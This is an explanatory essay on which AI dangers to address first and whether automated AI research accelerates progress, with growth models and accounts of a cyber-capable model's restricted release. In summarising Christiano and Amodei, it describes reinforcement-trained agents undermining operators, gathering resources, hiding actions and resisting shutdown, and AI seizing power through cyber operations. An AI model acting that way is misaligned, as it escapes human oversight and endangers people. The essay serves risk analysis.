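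Other sceptics make narrower claims. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that he could be wrong. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a self-described moderate, recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. That is a reason to distrust precise dates, but the dangers could still arrive later.

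The recent evidence of acceleration is more relevant to research than to adoption. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on standard tests improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Anthropic commissioned the assessment. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns test scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor have always said are a poor guide to usefulness at work.

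Some people accept the bottlenecks and still expect rapid change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would still be a much faster change than the forty years that factories took to benefit from electricity.

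## Four views on which danger comes first

People who agree about how fast AI will advance still disagree about which danger to deal with first. The order matters partly because measures against one danger can make another worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives several examples in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). An overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Building AI slowly enough to keep it under control could let authoritarian governments overtake democratic ones, and the AI tools that democracies need against those governments could also serve a tyrant at home.

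Some of the disagreement comes from the word "first", which can mean soonest, likeliest or worst.

### Biology first

Biology is "by far" the area of misuse that worries Amodei most. He argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to make and release a plague is probably a highly trained molecular biologist with a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill large numbers of strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. A capable model could supply the skill. Amodei imagines it working like technical support, guiding an average person through the process over weeks or months and helping whenever a step went wrong.

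There have been exceptions. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

Unlike a nerve agent, a contagious pathogen can spread beyond the people first exposed to it. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Immunity and caution slow a real epidemic, but it spreads without further work by the attacker. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before vaccination and treatment can catch up.

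Amodei's worst case is "mirror life". The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and enzymes fit only one version. A bacterium built from the opposite version might be indigestible to everything on Earth, so it could spread unchecked and in the worst case crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten that. It is very uncertain whether anyone could make such bacteria and what they would do. But if the scientists are right, the worst biological outcome is about as bad as any that people fear from AI itself.

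Amodei ranks biological misuse above cyber attack for two reasons. He says cyber attacks are much less likely to kill people, and would certainly not do so on the same scale. He also sees some hope that cyber defence can keep up with attack, given enough investment. He does not directly compare biological misuse with job losses. He discusses the economy only after asking readers to suppose that the security risks are solved, although he calls the economic problems grave in their own right.

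He worries about individuals and small groups using AI to destroy, but he worries "likely substantially more so" about governments and other powerful actors using it to seize or hold power. He therefore ranks biology first only among the things a terrorist or lone attacker might do.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely heard, is that few people may want to carry out such an attack. A pathogen could infect the attacker, it can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and it has little appeal for people with military fantasies. An attack would also take months of careful work, and most disturbed people lack the patience. Amodei finds this convincing enough to bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks it is flimsy protection, because some terrorists are patient and one would be enough. He considers the risk of a major attack serious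 across millions of people and several years.

If the objection is right, an attack is less likely, but a successful one would still kill as many people. The objection should therefore matter much more to someone who ranks dangers by likelihood than it does to Amodei.

People who worry most about losing control of AI have a different objection. One commenter on the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing on the forum LessWrong, considered misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, so dangerous and so hard to prevent that terrorists' access to AI was a lesser worry. The commenter granted that misuse might become urgent immediately if researchers solved misalignment.

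### Cyber attack first

The best reason to put cyber attack first is that it is already happening. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real cyber security risks that could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

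Amodei orders the dangers by when he expects them to arrive, and doesn't claim that cyber attack is the gravest. Still, a hospital board or a central bank has good reason to start with the danger it faces this year. A cyber attacker needs no laboratory, and a method that works on one hospital may work on every other that uses the same software. The effects also spread from one service to the next. If the power fails, card payments stop and hospitals have to rely on generators.

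Computer security also protects the safeguards against other dangers. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons and add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but a thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. Amodei's proposals for regulation include strong security standards to protect those parameters. Even someone who fears biological misuse far more than cyber attack therefore has a reason to fund cyber defence early.

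Amodei himself raises the main objection to ranking cyber attack above biology. In a footnote to the June essay, he writes that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be much greater. After a cyber attack, engineers can usually restore a system from backups or rebuild it, although patients may die while a hospital's systems are down.

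However, when Amodei asks whether nuclear deterrence would still work against a country with very powerful AI, he suggests that the AI might attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A cyber attack that contributed to a nuclear war could kill as many people as an epidemic. A state is more likely than a criminal gang to attempt that, so the example doesn't show that ordinary cyber crime is more lethal. But the term "cyber attack" covers both, and their worst cases differ greatly in how many people they could kill.

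### Economic disruption first

Economic disruption comes from using AI as intended, so it doesn't require anyone to want to do harm. Serious disruption therefore seems more likely than a biological attack, and it would reach many households that no attacker would target. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also thinks the effects could last, and their duration matters more than their speed in ranking the dangers.

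Amodei considers it a real possibility that large job losses from AI would last. He argues that earlier machines replaced only a small part of what people can do, which left them plenty of other work to move into. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Very few do now, but most Americans who live elsewhere have jobs. People usually take this history as reassurance that displaced workers will find other work, but Amodei replies that if AI replaces thinking in general, it may be able to do that work as well.

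Permanent job losses would also threaten democracy. Ordinary citizens have some power over governments and employers because both need their work. Amodei fears that a few very rich people could control policy if the economy no longer needed most people's work. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of US output in his day, that the same share today would be about $600 billion, and that Elon Musk's fortune had already passed that by January 2026. Widespread job losses could also leave governments trying to handle the other dangers amid public anger and unrest.

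The job-loss proposals in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion to Amodei's June essay, depend heavily on how many people lose their jobs. In a milder scenario, the company would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments would have to replace the income of a large share of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a national wealth fund. Anthropic calls this "novel economic territory" and admits it is less certain of the answers. A government would also find it harder to correct its mistakes if most of its tax base had disappeared and its citizens had lost their bargaining power.

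Amodei proposes letting the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, but not one that only puts people out of work. For job losses, he favours measures such as wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job, and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs.

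80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, accepts that mass unemployment is a serious possibility, but its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that focusing on it misses "an even bigger story". Machines able to replace that much human work could change society as profoundly as farming or industry did, over decades or less. Unlike unemployment alone, some of the resulting dangers could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

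Someone who puts jobs first could answer that most people will feel the effects of advanced AI through their wages. Their incomes might fall years before anyone built a superintelligent system, if anyone ever did. That is a good reason to prepare for job losses early, but it doesn't make them the worst outcome.

### Loss of control or concentrated power first

Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff depends on how quickly world output doubles. He had long expected AI to advance relatively gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. That month, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in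 the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. Within six months of that, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligent systems.

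The second is the way developers train AI agents. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The agent may learn to pursue something that usually went along with reward, rather than what its developers wanted. It might then do better by undermining its operators, gathering resources and hiding what it had done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this is not just theoretical. An intelligence explosion would make the problem harder to solve and failure far worse. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he writes, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could die.

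He puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. A steady 4 percent a year would add up to only about 11.5 percent over three years, so he expects the yearly risk to rise, averaging about 6 percent in the second and third years. He says the figures express his subjective beliefs and are not the output of a model.

Other people's figures concern different events from Christiano's. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns after warning AI race could* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "a not unreasonable estimate" for human extinction, Semafor reports. Humans could lose control of AI without all dying, so averaging these numbers with Christiano's would mean very little.

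Christiano's statement doesn't compare loss of control with epidemics, cyber attacks or unemployment, but Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) does. Its author writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". The author thinks it could be more likely than not that AI will completely disempower humanity and drive it extinct, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

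The slogan is true, but it doesn't justify the ranking by itself. Protection against epidemics would be wasted if humanity died out anyway, but on Christiano's figures there is an 85 percent chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe over the next three years, and in that case a biological attack could still kill millions. Loss of control comes first only if it is likely enough, or its consequences bad enough, to outweigh what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

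People could also use AI to take control from everyone else. Autocrats have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Automated surveillance and drones that obey any order would remove that limit on their power. Amodei warns of "a surprise seizure of power" by a range of dangerous actors, and worries that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with AI on their own. His worst case is a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

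On this view, the other three dangers are partly ways of reaching the larger one. An AI system or a small group that wanted power could break into computers to gain money and processing capacity, or threaten a government with a pathogen. Amodei imagines AI systems dividing their efforts between cyber operations, physical technology and statecraft, and taking over existing robots to act in the physical world. 80,000 Hours adds that AI would have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if it were already doing crucial jobs in the economy. Some defences would therefore help whichever danger comes first. For example, securing a power company's network against criminals also makes it harder for a rogue AI to shut the company down.

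Amodei takes loss of control seriously, but he rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. The usual argument is that more power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power. He says this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. Models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they train on, and later training seems to select among these motives rather than give the model a single goal. He still thinks some models could become destructive for stranger reasons, such as imitating the rebellious machines in science fiction.

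A second LessWrong reader replied that even if one developer built a capable AI that didn't seek power, another could build a stronger one that did. This possibility would matter most in a race between developers. But the argument assumes that seeking power makes a system substantially stronger, which is part of what Amodei doubts.

Amodei's objection weakens Christiano's 15 percent estimate less than it weakens the belief that extinction is more likely than not. Christiano's estimate only requires power-seeking to be reasonably likely, not inevitable, in systems that developers build quickly and don't fully understand, and Amodei's own account of training gives some support to that.

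The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Christiano and Hubinger, however, are mainly worried about future models, and an intelligence explosion could produce models with these abilities in months.

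### What divides the four views

Part of the disagreement is over how much probability should count. Someone who ranks dangers by likelihood will put cyber attacks and job losses ahead of the others. Amodei doesn't rank them that way, and he warns at the start of his January essay that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". To refute him, a critic would have to show that a biological attack is unlikely enough to outweigh the millions of deaths it might cause.

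People also choose different cases to compare. A typical cyber attack is much less harmful than the worst imaginable epidemic, but a typical attempt at a biological attack might fail and kill nobody. Comparing a typical case of one danger with the worst case of another makes the second look worse than it is. A fairer comparison covers the whole range of outcomes for both, including cyber attacks that help start wars.

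Someone might fear a seizure of power more than an epidemic that killed more people, because the seizure could be harder to reverse. Survivors of an epidemic could rebuild and choose their own governments, but people living under a dictatorship maintained by machines might never get that chance, and neither might their descendants. How much this matters depends on how much weight someone gives to people who aren't born yet.

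The hardest disagreement to settle with evidence is whether to give full weight to dangers that have never occurred. Epidemics have killed millions, criminals have shut down hospitals' computers, and many towns have lost their main employer. But losing control of a superintelligent machine has no precedent, because nobody has built one. Some critics therefore dismiss estimates of its probability, and Axios quotes the complaint that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling".

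Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, a 10 percent risk estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Almost nobody would accept the same risk from a plane or a drug. The comparison is a little unfair, because estimates of the risk of flying are based on records of millions of flights, while the figure for AI is based on judgement. But the lack of such a record for AI is not evidence that it is safe. Someone who gives almost no weight to unprecedented dangers will rank loss of control last however fast AI improves, and would change that ranking only after it was too late to act on it.

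## Whether automating AI research makes progress speed up

Christiano's warning and the thought experiment of a century in a decade both assume that AI research gets much faster once AI systems do it. More researchers usually make faster progress, but a field uses up its easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses an imaginary company to show when automating AI research makes progress speed up. The company's chips can run a single AI researcher, which produces one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before.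 The two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes just over a month. If each doubling takes three times as many papers instead, the two researchers need three months to write the next six, and the doubling after that takes four and a half months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

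### The growth model

Economists write this as an equation. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do with it. Once AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A is then

Ȧ/A = c·A^(λ−β)

Here Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra research effort yields. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.

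If λ exceeds β, each doubling is quicker than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 17 months |
| 0 | the same | 30 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 61 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 23 months, but real limits would prevent this. A fixed stock of chips can do only so many calculations a second, and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. At some point, ideas become so hard to find that λ − β falls below zero.

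Nobody knows how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

The slowing growth in the bottom row is still a concern because it can be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month and each later one took 35 percent longer, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. They think leading systems now improve by roughly that much in a year, with the help of better chips and more spending. But the thirtyfold software improvement would come when AI could already do all AI research. The starting pace can therefore matter as much as whether growth accelerates.

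### How hard ideas become to find

Researchers usually estimate r, the ratio of λ to β. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson's best evidence comes from computer vision. The research group Epoch AI compared the fall in the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system with the growth in the number of researchers in the field, and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in programmers and computer science graduates. That gives an r of about 4,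 which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better tools around a finished model and abilities that no earlier model had. Eth and Davidson think each omission might double r, and arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had more computing power every year while the historical gains were made, whereas their scenario holds the stock of chips constant. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" under those conditions. But the range includes both progress that soon slows down and a very fast explosion, and the adjustments behind it are mostly judgement.

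### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90 percent range extends well below 1.

In their appendix, they average the central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. After 17 months, progress would be ten times faster, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

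The arithmetic is correct, but the same equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, so the five-week figure comes just two months before the model breaks down. The figure also depends heavily on λ − β, as the next table shows for the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ − β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
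| 0.2 | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 10-billion-fold |

In the last row, r is still about 1.1, so in principle progress accelerates, but software would probably reach its limits long before it became ten billion times better. An r slightly above 1 is therefore not enough for an explosion.

The estimated λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the standard model, which Ord describes, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew alongside the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. That could explain the high λ. If λ is actually 1 and the ratio r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If the estimate of r is also too high, the speed-up takes longer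 or never happens.

Other simplifications make the calculation too cautious. It starts from today's pace, although a company that had automated its research might have millions of AI researchers from the first day. It also treats a smarter AI researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case better models would add more than the equation allows.

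Nobody has tested such equations on a workforce that large, and economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects that the more agents and computing power a company adds, the more of the work will be lost or repeated. In the model, this would mean that λ falls as the workforce grows. He thinks that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

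### The time between generations

The growth equation assumes that each improvement is used immediately to find the next one. In reality, a company may have to train a new model first. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and he proves that if it is fixed, the level of AI software can't reach infinity in a finite time.

If every generation takes three months, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite, however large the individual gains are. If each generation takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, infinitely many fit into a finite period and a vertical rise is possible. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, infinitely many don't fit, because the sum of those times grows without limit.

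This does not rule out very fast progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation takes three months, the first doubles the software's efficiency, and each later one multiplies it by the square of the previous gain. The gains are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times, so after a year the software is about 33,000 times as efficient, although the curve never becomes vertical. Ord says that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

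His result does cast doubt on the later months of Chan and colleagues' calculation. A leading training run today takes three months or more. By the third doubling, which begins about eight months in, software is doubling in less time than that, and by month 17 it is doubling every two weeks. A company could keep up only by improving models it had already trained or by training new ones much faster.

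Eth and Davidson think a company could use more efficient training both to shorten its training runs and to build larger systems. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could finish each run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a larger system. Ord expects each kind of improvement to take some minimum time. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but the model itself limits how much that helps. Improving pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened each round of improvement, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

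### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Much of the dispute is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses 1 percent as much computing power as the company's largest training run. The company can then run a hundred tests with the computing power of one large run. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, each test can train a much better model, but so can the large run whose result the test is meant to predict. The company can therefore still run only a hundred informative tests. If the test models can stay as capable as they are today, the same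 improvement lets it run a thousand.

Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, the software feedback loop can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu themselves call those findings inconclusive in a paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues.

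People who expect the loop to continue point out that small experiments can already predict large results. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI accurately forecast some of GPT-4's properties before training it, using systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. The same people add that abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment once its result is clear. But if half of all experiments are wasted, preventing that waste can at most double the number of useful ones.

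However, some of the best ideas work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer greatly improves performance in large training runs but makes relatively little difference in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. This evidence seems more relevant than the GPT-4 forecasts, which predicted how a design OpenAI had already chosen would perform when scaled up. An automated researcher would also have to choose among new designs, and might choose the wrong one based on a small test.

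A company that automated its research would keep buying chips. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that can pay for more. New chips would ease the shortage over years, but they would arrive too slowly to keep pace with software that improved twofold every few weeks.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes the work by itself under high-level human supervision. The index rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August.

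Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' misjudgements could affect the result. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The actual speed-up could be larger, because people also use AI for much of the remaining work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about a system that can design its own successor without people.

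The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but the models rarely succeeded at complex debugging. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. An automated system has written a research paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Kapoor and Narayanan found that agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research.

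An AI that is good mainly at optimisation could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI improves the low-level code that runs on the chips, and this code already achieves half of the chips' theoretical speed. Perfect code would double the speed, and then progress of that kind would stop. For acceleration to continue, AI would also have to get better at the other parts of research.

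### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Cunningham and colleagues note that research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about threefold a year, so tripling efficiency seems to require tripling effort. Tripling efficiency also adds about 7 points to a model's score on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must roughly triple the productivity of research, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the first coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points don't quite double productivity,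 so the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

The 9 percent comes from what engineers say about their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about 4. Such answers are hard to interpret because someone who writes code four times as fast may not make discoveries four times as fast.

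The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort grew no faster than they assume, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would already exceed it. But effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Their result is a reason to doubt that an explosion has already begun, but it is weak evidence about whether one will begin next year.

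Overall measures of AI progress don't show whether automating research speeds it up either. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. It used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. But this speedup began when AI wrote very little of the code at leading companies, so automated research can't have caused most of it at first. Epoch's index has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, while AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's test scores recently improved twice as fast as before, which is stronger evidence of a change but concerns only one company.

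A steady rise on an index can also hide acceleration. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear on the Elo rating scale. Each step up that scale multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same progress looks exponential when plotted as odds. No one has shown which scale is right for general intelligence.

### When full automation might come

Chan and colleagues extend METR's trend and find that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The result depends on which part of the trend they extend. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, takes five doublings. That is 15 months at the recent pace and almost three years at the earlier one. METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours, so it can't yet check which pace is right.

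An AI system that can complete longer tasks may still be unable to automate research fully. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kind of task in METR's test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and research may need both.

Clark puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more, but his forecast doesn't cover an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project produced the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the much stronger claim that an explosion by the same date is more than 50 percent likely. On Chan and colleagues' central numbers, progress becomes ten times faster 17 months after full automation, so if automation came at the end of 2028, progress wouldn't reach that pace until the middle of 2030. For an explosion by the end of 2028, automation would have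 to come sooner or progress would have to jump as soon as it came.

Erdil's estimate of around 20 percent for the same event is easier to reconcile with Clark's. A 60 percent chance of full automation by then, multiplied by a one in three chance that automation quickly leads to an explosion, gives 20 percent. So people who disagree about how likely an explosion is may agree about automation and differ over λ, β and the supply of chips.

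### An experiment that could settle it

To test the software feedback loop, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Using AI researchers instead of people would make this cheaper. A company could also ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra AI researchers speed up the work almost as much without more chips for experiments as with them, scarce computing power is not yet a serious obstacle. If they barely help without more chips, the loop will stall unless the company buys some.

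The most convincing evidence that automating AI research makes progress speed up would be a series of doublings in software efficiency, each quicker than the last, at a company whose chips and human staff stayed the same. Leading companies keep adding chips and staff, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress comes from AI. They could estimate it if companies published how much they spend on human researchers, on experiments and on running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports on such figures, and Ord would add the generation time to those reports.

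Even then, Ord warns, measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because the returns to research could change later. But several doublings in a row, each faster than the last and achieved with the same chips and staff, would show that AI was already accelerating its own development. Each doubling would also leave less time to respond.

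## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a jump in cyber capability

Cyber capability has already jumped suddenly once. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first, hoping they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Defenders have since found far more flaws than they have fixed.

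### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a company that automated AI research would get better hacking tools as a by-product, because coding is one of the skills it would most want to improve.

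Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its first members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Many other organisations rely on these members' software, so one repair can protect a large number of users.

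Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and thought that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October, the company opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access.

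Restricting a model helps only while attackers can't get an equivalent elsewhere. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

### Tests on simulated networks

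The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gives Anthropic's claims some independent support. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network. To take over the whole network, a model has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

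A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The later version also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that one before, and the first version had got stuck in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. So Schneier seems wrong if he means that the model was no advance on earlier ones, but Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was small. AISI dates both models' jumps to April.

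Like METR, AISI estimates a time horizon, but for cyber tasks and at an 80 percent success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. After a year, models can handle tasks about three times as long at the first pace and about six times as long at the second.

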